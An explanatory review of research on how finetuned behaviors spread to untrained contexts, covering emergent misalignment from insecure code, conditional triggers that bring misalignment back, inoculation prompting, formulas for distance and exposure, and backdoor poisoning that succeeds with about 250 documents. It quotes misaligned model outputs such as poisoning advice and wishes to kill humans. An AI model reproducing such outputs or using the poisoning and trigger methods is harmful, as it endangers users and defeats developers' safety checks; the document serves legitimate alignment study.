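# How trained behaviors reach new contexts: closest training context, total exposure, or something else

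## What it means for a trained behavior to spread

A language model is a program that continues text, and developers usually train it in two rounds. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of writing. In finetuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with the response they want. This training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it tends to respond that way. Finetuning turns a general text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, declines to help with crimes and stays polite.

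No finetuning set covers every situation a model will meet, so developers rely on trained behavior carrying over to new ones. A model trained on a few thousand refusals of dangerous requests, for example, should also refuse dangerous requests that weren't in its training data. Unwanted behavior carries over too. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers finetuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice and then asked it for ten quick ways to get money. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

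Researchers disagree about what determines how strongly a trained behavior carries over to a new situation. It might depend on how similar the new situation is to the closest one in the training data, or on the total amount of training. Every example might contribute, with similar ones contributing more. Or the model might infer a trait that explains its training data and act on that trait wherever it seems to apply.

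### Contexts, rates and distances

A *behavior* is a recognisable way of responding, such as refusing, flattering or giving unsafe advice. A *context* is the kind of prompt or situation in which the model responds, including the topic, language, format, available tools and system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message). "How do I make a quick buck?" is one context when a user asks it plainly and another when the system prompt tells the model to write its answer as a Python string. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, finetuned models on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat. The models answered such questions acceptably when asked plainly, but often malevolently when told to answer as a Python string.

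The *expression rate* is the share of a model's responses in a given context that show the behavior. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) call it the "persona elicitation rate". They take prompts from one domain, such as cooking, and sample the finetuned model's responses. A second language model then labels each response as showing the behavior, not showing it, or degenerate (incoherent or stuck in repetition). They discard the evaluation if a quarter or more of the responses are degenerate, because gibberish from a damaged model is poor evidence of a learned behavior.

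Language-model judges score responses only roughly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's scores with human ratings of 200 responses and found a correlation of about 0.6. A gap of a few percentage points between two studies with different judges may not reflect a real difference in behavior.

A behavior *spreads* when finetuning raises its expression rate in a context where nobody trained it. Identifying those contexts takes some care. The standard test for spread includes a question about making a quick buck, to which a model finetuned on risky financial advice will plausibly give a risky answer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) treats such answers as in-domain and adds a classifier to screen them out.

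*Exposure* is the number of training examples that show the behavior, counting repetitions, so 200 examples seen three times each give an exposure of 600. *Distance* is harder to measure because contexts have no standard scale. Li and colleagues used the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt. Before finetuning, they recorded the activations for the training prompts at one layer and averaged them. They defined a test prompt's distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its activations and that average. This distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

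Across twelve pairings of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful responses after finetuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That average uses the best-performing layer for each pairing, so it overstates the typical strength of the relationship, though the pattern held across many layers. Measuring distance with text embeddings or gradients would give different numbers and perhaps a different ordering of contexts.

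### The insecure-code experiment

Much of the later evidence builds on an experiment that Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues reported in February 2025. They adapted an existing dataset into 6,000 examples, each pairing a request for simple code with a response that contained a security hole and didn't disclose it. They finetuned several models, including GPT-4o, on these examples and then asked them questions unrelated to programming. When given a complaint about a husband, a finetuned model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. When asked for its wish, it replied that it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. The researchers named this effect *emergent misalignment*, meaning broadly harmful behavior that appears after finetuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain.

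According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), GPT-4o finetuned on insecure code gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without that finetuning almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, attribute the gap to how the questions were selected. Betley's team chose the eight questions behind the higher figure after the fact, because the answers were interesting, but had fixed the 48 behind the lower figure in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better estimate of how often the model misbehaves in general. The higher figure is still informative because it shows that the behavior appeared far more often in some untrained contexts than in others, and an account of spread has to explain which contexts those are.

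The controls narrow down what the model learned. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the study he co-wrote, Owain Evans reported no misalignment after finetuning on secure code, and next to none when the code was insecure but the user had asked for it and given a reason. So flawed code alone did not produce the effect, which seemed to require a response that wronged an unsuspecting user. The insecure-code model also behaved quite differently from a model finetuned to comply with harmful requests, and it still refused most such requests, so a simple loss of safety training does not explain the result.

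Dubiński and colleagues later qualified the second control. They found that GPT-4.1 did show significant misalignment after training on the code that users had asked for, when the test questions included cues from the training prompts. Evans described a similar effect in the main experiment, where the model gave more misaligned answers when the same questions were put in a prompt that resembled the coding tasks.

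Other groups have reproduced the effect, far more readily in some models than in others. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) scored answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers. GPT-4o scored 93 before finetuning, 96 after finetuning on secure code and 68 after finetuning on insecure code. For GPT-4.1, the scores were 93, 94 and 42. In the open model Qwen3-235B, secure code lowered the score by 11 points and insecure code lowered it by 21 more, so comparing the insecure-code model only with the original would overstate the harm from the insecure examples. Schreiber and Goldstein tested twelve open models and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

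Emergent misalignment does not require training on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced it by training on incorrect advice in each of eight domains, including health, law and mathematics. The rates were higher than with insecure code. Correct advice in the same domains did not produce the effect.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines the phenomenon more strictly. Finetuning must make misaligned behavior more common on prompts outside the training domain, the content of the misbehavior must also fall outside that domain, and the change must be in behavior rather than a loss of ability. According to the paper, reported rates depend on the dataset, the model and the training setup, so numbers from different experiments are seldom directly comparable.

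### Three views as formulas

Suppose developers have trained a behavior in several contexts and want to know its expression rate $r$ in a new one. Trained context $i$ contains $n_i$ examples of the behavior and lies at distance $d_i$ from the new context. We can then write three of the views in one line each.

Nearest-context view:

$$r = f\left(\min_i d_i\right)$$

Total-exposure view:

$$r = g\left(\sum_i n_i\right)$$

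Weighted-sum view:

$$r = g\left(\sum_i n_i\, e^{-d_i/h}\right)$$

Here $f$ falls as the distance grows and $g$ rises with the sum. Both give a rate between 0 and 1, and their exact shapes will depend on the model and training recipe. The constant $h$ sets how slowly influence fades with distance. Each additional $h$ of distance cuts an example's weight to about 37% of its previous value. The exponential is a convenient choice, but researchers can also estimate each example's weight directly, as an influence score.

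The first two formulas are the extremes of the third. When $h$ is very large compared with every distance, each exponential is close to 1 and the weighted sum becomes $\sum_i n_i$, the total exposure. For the other extreme, call the closest context number 1 and take its term outside:

$$\sum_i n_i\, e^{-d_i/h} = n_1 e^{-d_1/h}\left[1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} \frac{n_i}{n_1}\, e^{-(d_i - d_1)/h}\right]$$

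Every difference $d_i - d_1$ is positive, so as $h$ shrinks, the terms in the inner sum go to zero and only the closest context counts. Its size $n_1$ stays in the formula but matters less and less, because ten times as many examples make up for only $2.3h$ of extra distance (2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10), which also shrinks to zero. In the limit, whichever of two new contexts is nearer to its closest trained context shows the behavior more.

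Take three trained contexts at distances 1, 3 and 4, holding 100, 1,000 and 5,000 examples.

| Distance | Examples | Contribution at h = 0.5 | Share | Contribution at h = 5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13.5 | 76.5% | 81.9 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 14.0% | 548.8 | 19.1% |
| 4 | 5,000 | 1.7 | 9.5% | 2,246.6 | 78.1% |

At $h = 0.5$, the closest context supplies just over 76% of the sum, although it holds fewer than 2% of the examples. At $h = 5$, the farthest and largest context supplies about 78%. The two contribute equally at an $h$ of roughly 0.77. Two people who agree on the weighted sum can therefore give opposite advice if they assume different values of $h$. Deleting the 100 closest examples would remove three quarters of the sum at $h = 0.5$ but only 3% at $h = 5$.

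### Why the shared-trait view has no such formula

On the shared-trait view, the model learns a description of the speaker that makes the training data likely, and responds as that speaker would. Its behavior in a new context depends on what the training examples have in common and on which explanations of that the model can easily learn. The number of examples and their similarity to the new context matter only indirectly.

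Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the assistant names a bird species by a name that people used in the 19th century and no longer use. When they asked the finetuned model how many states the US has, it answered 38. By topic, that question is nowhere near a request to name a bird. They explain the result in Bayesian terms:

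$$P(\text{trait} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{trait}) \times P(\text{trait})$$

A speaker from the 19th century would give the old bird names, and so would a speaker who talks like someone from the 19th century only when discussing birds. Both fit the data equally well, which is the first factor, so the choice between them depends on the second, the prior. Betley and colleagues suggest that pretraining text contains many speakers of the first kind and none of the second.

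Calculating an expression rate from this would require a list of every trait the model might infer, a prior for each, and a way to work out how each trait would appear in the new context. Nobody has these, and Betley and colleagues think a general predictive theory may be difficult to develop.

People's predictions of how finetuning will change a model are not very reliable. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict a behavior that each of 64 finetuning datasets would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The datasets came from a project that looks for surprising side effects, so people may well do better on ordinary data. A frontier language model scored 86% on the same set, so the data did contain usable clues, even if no one has written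 down the rule that connects them to the outcome.

### Breadth and closeness rise together

An obvious experiment is to add contexts to the training set and measure the expression rate in an untrained one. Each added context raises total exposure and either shortens the distance to the nearest trained context or leaves it unchanged. When the distance shrinks, all three formulas give a higher rate. The shared-trait view also suggests a higher rate, because a behavior that appears in medical, legal and cooking questions is hard to explain as a quirk of one topic. A finding that broader training spreads a behavior further is therefore compatible with every view.

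Training in more contexts tends to bring the closest one nearer to a new context, even when nobody picks them for that purpose. If the distances from trained contexts to the new one are random draws spread evenly between 0 and 10, the closest of $k$ contexts is on average $10/(k+1)$ away. That is 5 for one context, 2 for four and 1 for nine.

This problem arose early in instruction tuning, which is finetuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. The method was appealing because models did well "zero-shot", meaning on tasks absent from the training data. *The Right Time Matters* (2024) disputes that label, reporting that error on the test tasks dropped suddenly when the model reached training examples that closely resembled them.

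Adding contexts while holding total exposure fixed leaves fewer examples for each context, so it does not isolate the effect of adding contexts. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) faced this trade-off in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, where they trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on up to sixteen integer tasks. Every model got 20,000 training updates, regardless of the number of tasks. They then finetuned each model on twenty examples of a new task, which was to find the number just before a given number. Models trained on eight tasks reached 72% accuracy, compared with 0.3% for models trained on four.

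That result is weak evidence for breadth because the eight tasks included finding the number just *after* a given number and the four did not. When the researchers removed that one task from the eight, accuracy fell to 17%. Meng and colleagues note that this also changed the size of the mixture and the exposure per task. But if the number of updates stayed the same, the model got more practice on each of the seven remaining tasks, so losing the closely related task is the most likely cause of the drop. The remaining 17% might be a benefit of breadth, but with three runs and a standard deviation of 13 points, it is weak evidence of one.

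Models trained on all sixteen tasks, including the close neighbor, reached only 21% accuracy. Doubling their updates gave each task about as much practice as it got in the eight-task models, and accuracy rose to 36%. Transfer was then half as strong as in the eight-task models, even though the nearest task and the exposure to it were the same and total exposure was twice as large. None of the three formulas allows for that drop. The extra tasks may have interfered with the useful one, and the formulas have no term for interference. But these results come from small networks doing arithmetic, so they are weak evidence for rejecting the formulas as accounts of how behaviors spread in language models.

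## The view that a behavior follows the closest trained context

The best evidence that a behavior follows the closest trained context comes from models that seem harmless until a prompt shares some feature with their harmful training data.

Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, varying the share of insecure code from 0% to 100%. They asked each model the eight emergent-misalignment questions both plainly and with a coding prompt, which told the model to fill in a template and answer with a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

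| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In each row, the same models answered the same questions in the plain and coding versions, so total exposure can't explain a gap of more than 20 points between them. Under the coding prompt, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users even on topics unrelated to programming.

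However, these results don't quite fit the formula $f(\min_i d_i)$. GPT-4o finetuned on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers to about 20% of plain questions and 65% of questions with coding cues. When harmless chat made up a tenth of the data, the rate on plain questions was below 0.4%. The chat doesn't change how far a plain question is from the closest insecure-code example, so the formula predicts no drop. The formula fits better if the closest example of *any* kind, harmful or harmless, determines the response. A plain question is closest to the harmless chat, and a question in a code template is closest to the insecure code. This would also explain why so little chat was enough, since the number of more distant examples wouldn't matter.

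The rates under the coding prompt are harder to reconcile with this view, because they rise with the share of insecure code although the closest training context stays the same. The share of insecure code is 4.5 times as large in the second row as in the first, while the misalignment rate is only 12% higher for GPT-4o and 39% higher for GPT-4.1. Exposure therefore seems to have a modest effect even when closeness doesn't change. These rates are averages, and some of the results behind them move the other way. When the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish, its misaligned answers became less common over part of the range as the share of insecure code rose.

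Insecure code and friendly chat differ in almost every way, so a model can easily separate them. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used harmful and harmless examples that were much more alike. All were recipes, but only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, then asked it the eight questions in an ordinary version and a version with a maritime theme. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one who asked it to pick historical guests for a seafood dinner. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these questions.

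A question about making money in shipping has little in common with a recipe for poisoned fish except the theme of the sea. That theme also separated the harmful recipes from the harmless ones. If closeness explains this result, the measure of closeness must give the sea theme far more weight than the rest of the text.

Later training can also weaken a behavior in contexts close to the harmful data. When the researchers finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples, the misalignment rate under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%. That was about ten times the rate on plain questions, but far below the rates from mixed training. Closeness alone can't explain the drop, because the insecure code was still the closest training context to that prompt.

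### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* is a way to train a model on flawed data while limiting how far the flaw spreads. Developers request the unwanted behavior in the training prompts, with an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leave the instruction out when people use the model. A harmful response is unsurprising after such an instruction, so training on it should change the model's general tendencies less.

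However, the behavior can still depend on the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that finetuning makes the training responses more likely both by shifting the model's behavior in general and by teaching tendencies that depend on particular features of the prompt. When every harmful example begins with the same instruction, a tendency that depends on the instruction fits the data as well as a general one. If the model learns the tendency that depends on the instruction, the behavior doesn't appear when the instruction is left out, but the model can still produce it when the instruction is included.

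Their most extreme case used 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4.1 finetuned on this data called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a user asked its name in that format. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models gave Hitler's name no more than 1% of the time without the instruction, and almost always with it.

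Prompts that merely resembled the instruction had erratic effects. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced the name in 0% of responses from some models and 90% from others, even though their training runs differed only in the random seed. A distance computed from the text is the same for all these models, so it can't explain why they differ. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the name back at substantial rates.

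*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar failure in models whose inoculation prompts contained an invented word. Negating the prompt often still brought out misaligned behavior, and results again varied widely between seeds. An instruction and its negation share most of their words despite having very different meanings.

Shared words don't explain every case. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The finetuned model became misaligned again under the system prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a model finetuned on secure code. The two prompts have little in common except their form, a short statement of what the assistant is.

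In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure to predict which prompts bring a behavior back. They finetuned two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on five kinds of bad advice, always with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% with the instruction.

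The researchers then tried many other system prompts and measured how similar each was to the training context in two ways. The first compared text embeddings of the prompts, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The second compared hidden states, the model's internal activations just before it begins to answer. They did the same for models that had learned to write in capital letters after an instruction to do so. The table shows the rank correlation between each kind of similarity and how often the behavior returned.

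| Behavior and model size | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

These correlations are high, but Kwon and colleagues took the hidden states from the finetuned models just before the models answered. By then, the state may already reflect the kind of answer the model is about to give. Two prompts that both lead to malicious answers could produce similar states for that reason alone, so the similarity may be a sign of the behavior rather than its cause. Kwon and colleagues describe the result as correlational. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring distance in the model before finetuning.

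### Effects that fade with distance

If closeness matters, a trained behavior should weaken as test questions become less like the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this with *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and the final rounds of training. Tomek Korbak and his colleagues started with a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

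On multiple-choice questions about AI systems in similar situations, the copy that had read about good behavior scored highest and the one that had read about bad behavior scored lowest. The gap was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents. On seven more varied chat evaluations, the two midtrained copies scored about the same on all but two, and the copy that had read about bad behavior did better on one of those. On tests where the model worked as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly among the three copies.

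Each set of documents was nearly 40 times as large as the set of 6,000 insecure-code examples, yet its influence barely extended beyond questions like those in the documents. A simple count of examples doesn't easily explain this, but the result doesn't prove that distance was responsible, because the reasoning training tended to erase the effects of midtraining. The documents also described what AI systems do, whereas the insecure-code examples trained the model's own responses.

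The kind of training data seems to affect how far its influence extends. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), researchers finetuned models on politically liberal or conservative conversations. The models' views shifted less on questions further from politics, as the nearest-context view predicts. But the training also changed the models' behavior on a separate task that tests for gender bias. The researchers trained other models on invented documents about subjects such as factory farming and the gig economy. Those documents changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and had no effect on the separate tasks. In the weighted-sum formula, conversations seem to have a larger $h$ than documents.

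*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a narrower effect. Finetuning models on well-behaved examples about privacy, safety or gender equality made misaligned answers more common in the same domain, but for most models and domains it hardly affected the other two. The main exception was privacy questions put to Llama models, though privacy training still had a much larger effect on them than safety training did. In Llama-3.2-3B, misaligned answers to those questions rose from 2.4% to 31.2% after training on privacy examples and to 13.0% after training on safety examples.

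### The closest example or the average one

Most of these studies taught the behavior in one context at a time, so all the relevant examples were at roughly the same distance from the new context. Their results show that closeness matters, but not whether the closest examples matter more than the rest. Testing that requires training data at several distances.

*The Right Time Matters* describes an early attempt, in which researchers finetuned LLaMA-2-7B on about 29,000 examples from 1,600 tasks and tested it on 225 other tasks. They measured its loss, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the correct response. They also sorted the training examples by similarity to the test set, putting the most similar either first (*nearest-first*) or last (*farthest-first*). Loss fell faster and further with nearest-first training than with random order, and farthest-first training did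 worst.

That comparison can't separate the closest example from the average one, because the researchers sorted by a score that combined both. In an appendix, they examined the two separately. At each stage of training, they calculated the minimum, average and maximum distances between the test examples and all the training examples seen so far, as well as the distance to the centroid (the average of the training examples' embeddings). When they grouped the training examples by task, the sudden drops in loss came at about the same time as drops in the minimum distance. The average and centroid distances followed almost identical curves to each other, but those curves didn't match the loss in the same way.

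This favors the closest example over the average one, but not over a weighted sum. When examples were grouped by task, up to 20 similar ones arrived together. The first reduced the minimum distance and the rest increased the model's exposure to nearby data, so a weighted sum with a small $h$ would also jump at that point. The match was also judged by inspecting loss curves, and loss measures how well the model predicts correct responses, not how often it shows a particular behavior.

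Another experiment in *The Right Time Matters* comes closer to testing quantity. The researchers trained two models on equal numbers of examples from a pool of more than a million. One model saw only examples similar to the test set, while the other saw similar examples in the first half of training and dissimilar ones in the second. The two loss curves looked alike, so replacing the second half of the similar examples with dissimilar ones made little difference. In a further pair of runs, both models started with dissimilar examples, and only one later received similar ones. Its loss fell further when those arrived. The learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model, declined during training, so this result understates how much late examples could help.

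The distinction matters for the most direct evidence on emergent misalignment. The correlation of −0.73 that Li and colleagues found was with the distance to the centroid of the training prompts, which behaves like an average distance. To see why, scale the vectors for a test prompt $x$ and training prompts $t_1, \dots, t_n$ to length 1, and call the centroid $m$. The average cosine similarity between the test prompt and the training prompts is then

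$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x \cdot t_i = x \cdot m$$

The cosine similarity between $x$ and the centroid is the same number divided by the length of $m$. That length is the same for every test prompt, so the two measures rank test prompts in the same order.

With two trained contexts, the average distance and the minimum distance can give different predictions. Suppose contexts A and B are at right angles (a distance of 1) and contain the same number of examples.

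| Test prompt | Distance to A | Distance to B | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as context A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Halfway between A and B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The behavior should be more common on the first prompt if the minimum distance matters, and more common on the second if the average distance matters, even though no training example lies there. Li and colleagues finetuned each model on a single dataset, where prompts near the centroid are usually also near some training examples. Their correlation is therefore good evidence that closeness matters, but it doesn't favor the nearest-context view over the weighted-sum view.

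A nearest-neighbor test predicts transfer well in image recognition, but it has no bearing on the nearest-context view because it never compares the new images with the ones from pretraining. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2025) reports over 42,000 experiments on which measures predict how well a pretrained image classifier will do on a new dataset. The most reliable was a k-nearest-neighbor test. For an image in the new dataset, the test finds the 200 most similar images in that same dataset, according to the pretrained network, and uses their labels to guess the image's label. If the guesses are accurate, the network already separates the new categories well.

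Sorkhei and colleagues also measured the average distance from each new image to the closest image in the pretraining data. This distance predicted the benefit of pretraining fairly well when both the type of image and the task changed, but poorly when only one of them did. When only the type of image changed, the k-nearest-neighbor test again predicted the benefit best, followed by distances between the two datasets as wholes. This is mild evidence against a special role for the closest example, though image classifiers may differ from language models in this respect.

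### Choosing a measure of distance

Predicting behavior from the closest trained context requires a definition of "close". Shared topic is often a poor measure, though it is the obvious one. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built a grid of training data that crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They finetuned a model on harmful examples from one cell of the grid and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment generally spread more strongly to the same task on a different topic than to a different task on the same topic. It also spread strongly between tutoring and advice, possibly because both let the model tell users directly what to do.

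The researchers found the same pattern in an artificial language, where they could set the similarity of topics and tasks directly. They also had a language model rate how much room each prompt left for a coherent but harmful answer. Prompts with more room led to more misaligned answers after finetuning, even within the same topic and task. In a study that compares distant prompts with close ones, this difference could look like an effect of distance.

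Li and colleagues checked whether the open-endedness of the test prompts, rather than their distance from the training data, could explain the misalignment. In the three advice datasets, more open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, so the two explanations are hard to separate. With insecure code, open-endedness and distance were not linked, and distance still predicted misalignment.

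The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote the same training content either as requests for advice or as coding tasks. For example, a false claim about who may donate blood became the output of a short function. Models trained on the code versions showed 52.5% less misalignment on average when tested with ordinary questions. The coding prompts looked less like those questions than the advice prompts did.

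Format may also explain an apparent counterexample. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes finetuning a model on opinion surveys so that its answers match the distribution of human answers. Training on one topic improved the match on the other topics in all but one pairing. Measured by topic, the effect reached distant contexts with almost no loss, but all the questions were multiple-choice and therefore close in format. When the researchers asked questions that required written answers, they saw no discernible difference between the original and finetuned models.

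Measuring distance using a model's activations avoids having to choose between topic, task and format, but it requires other choices, such as which distance metric to use. For Gemma 3 finetuned on insecure code, Li and colleagues found that closer prompts drew more harmful responses when they used cosine distance. When they used Euclidean (straight-line) distance, closer prompts seemed to draw less harmful ones. In this model, activation vectors for different prompts point in nearly the same direction but vary greatly in length. Euclidean distance mostly reflected these differences in length, which cosine distance ignores.

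Distance also predicted harmfulness much better between different questions than between versions of the same question. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the eight standard questions, the correlation between distance and harmfulness ranged from −0.23 to +0.07. When they added random tokens to the end of a question, it ranged from −0.06 to −0.12. These small changes could still alter the responses considerably. A direction in activation space that the researchers fitted to the finetuned model's behavior was a better predictor, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. But finding that direction requires finetuning the model and scoring its responses, so developers can't use it to predict harmfulness before they train.

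### Behavior on unrelated prompts

The main objection to the nearest-context view is that trained behaviors also appear on prompts that seem unrelated to the training data. For example, GPT-4o finetuned only on insecure code gives malicious answers to plain questions about money, wishes and marriage. The view allows for this if $f$ falls slowly enough with distance, but then most of what a user might ask counts as "close".

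Repairing misaligned models raises a similar difficulty. Askin and colleagues took models that had learned harmful behavior in one cell of their grid and finetuned them on good examples from another. Good examples from almost any cell reduced misalignment to close to zero on a broad set of prompts. If the closest training data determined how a model behaves, good summaries of financial texts shouldn't fix harmful medical advice.

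A defender of this view could answer that the harmful behavior remained but the test failed to detect it, just as plain questions failed to detect it in the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on mixed data. This is less convincing here because the broad set included all four tasks, although an average over many prompts could still hide a small amount of remaining harmful behavior.

Another possible reply is that no chat prompt is unrelated to the training data. Chat models receive every conversation inside a fixed template, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The harmful training examples contain the same markers. If the behavior becomes tied to these markers, every chat prompt is close to the training data in the feature that triggers it. This would also explain why adding harmless chat to the training data works so well. The markers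 then appear in both harmful and harmless examples, so the behavior comes to depend on something that still distinguishes the two, such as the code template.

This reply is risky because any two prompts have something in common. The fish recipes and the maritime questions share the sea, the survey questions share a format, and even otherwise unrelated prompts share the chat template. If researchers may choose the relevant feature after seeing where a behavior appears, they can make the nearest-context view fit any result, so it predicts nothing.

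The template explanation is still falsifiable if its defenders commit to it in advance, because it predicts that changing the markers at test time will sharply reduce misbehavior on unrelated prompts. But it can't be the whole explanation, because all the chat prompts contain the markers and some still produce far more misbehavior than others. Another measure of distance has to account for those differences.

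For the view as a whole, too, researchers need to fix the measure of distance before they see the finetuned model's responses. Li and colleagues came close by calculating distances in the original model, and their measure failed on paraphrases, which shows that the view can be wrong when its terms are fixed. But they picked the layer after seeing the results. A stricter test would choose the layer and the formula on some datasets, then predict expression rates for models trained on others, including models trained in two or more well-separated contexts.

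## The view that a behavior follows total exposure

The basic argument for the total-exposure view is that a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on one topic can change how it responds to all the others. If every harmful example pushes the shared parameters a little further in the same direction, the behavior in a new context should depend on how many harmful examples the model saw, whatever context they came from. In several experiments, the amount of training predicted what a model learned even when the surrounding data varied enormously, which also supports the view.

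### Count, share and updates

"Amount of training" can mean three things, which researchers don't always separate. The *count* is the number of training examples that show the behavior, including repetitions. The *share* is the count divided by the size of the training set. The number of *updates* is how many times the model adjusts its parameters using at least one of those examples. A model adjusts its parameters once per batch of examples, so ten harmful examples contribute to one update if they are in the same batch and to ten if they are in separate batches.

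In these four invented training runs, B, C and D each differ from A in only one of the three.

| Run | Count of harmful examples | All examples | Batch size | Harmful examples in each affected batch | Share | Updates that include harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 100 |
| B | 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| C | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
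| D | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 |

If A and B show the behavior equally often, the share doesn't matter. Comparing A with C tests whether the number of updates matters, and comparing A with D tests whether the count does. Few experiments separate these three factors, because adding harmful examples to a training set usually raises all of them.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

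Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, compared runs like A and B on a large scale. They studied backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, here a particular phrase. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word pieces). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for each setup.

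The attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, a 22-fold difference. If success depended on this share, the largest model should have needed thousands of documents.

However, larger models also learn from fewer examples, so their size might have made up for the dilution. To check this, the researchers trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. They also resumed training one existing model, Pythia-6.9B, on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Its success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

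Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in finetuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

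For the Llama experiments, the researchers fitted a formula for the success rate in terms of the number of poisoned examples $\beta$ and the size of the training set $n$:

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, a training set that grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples needs only three or four more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact formula matters less than how weakly success depends on $n$.

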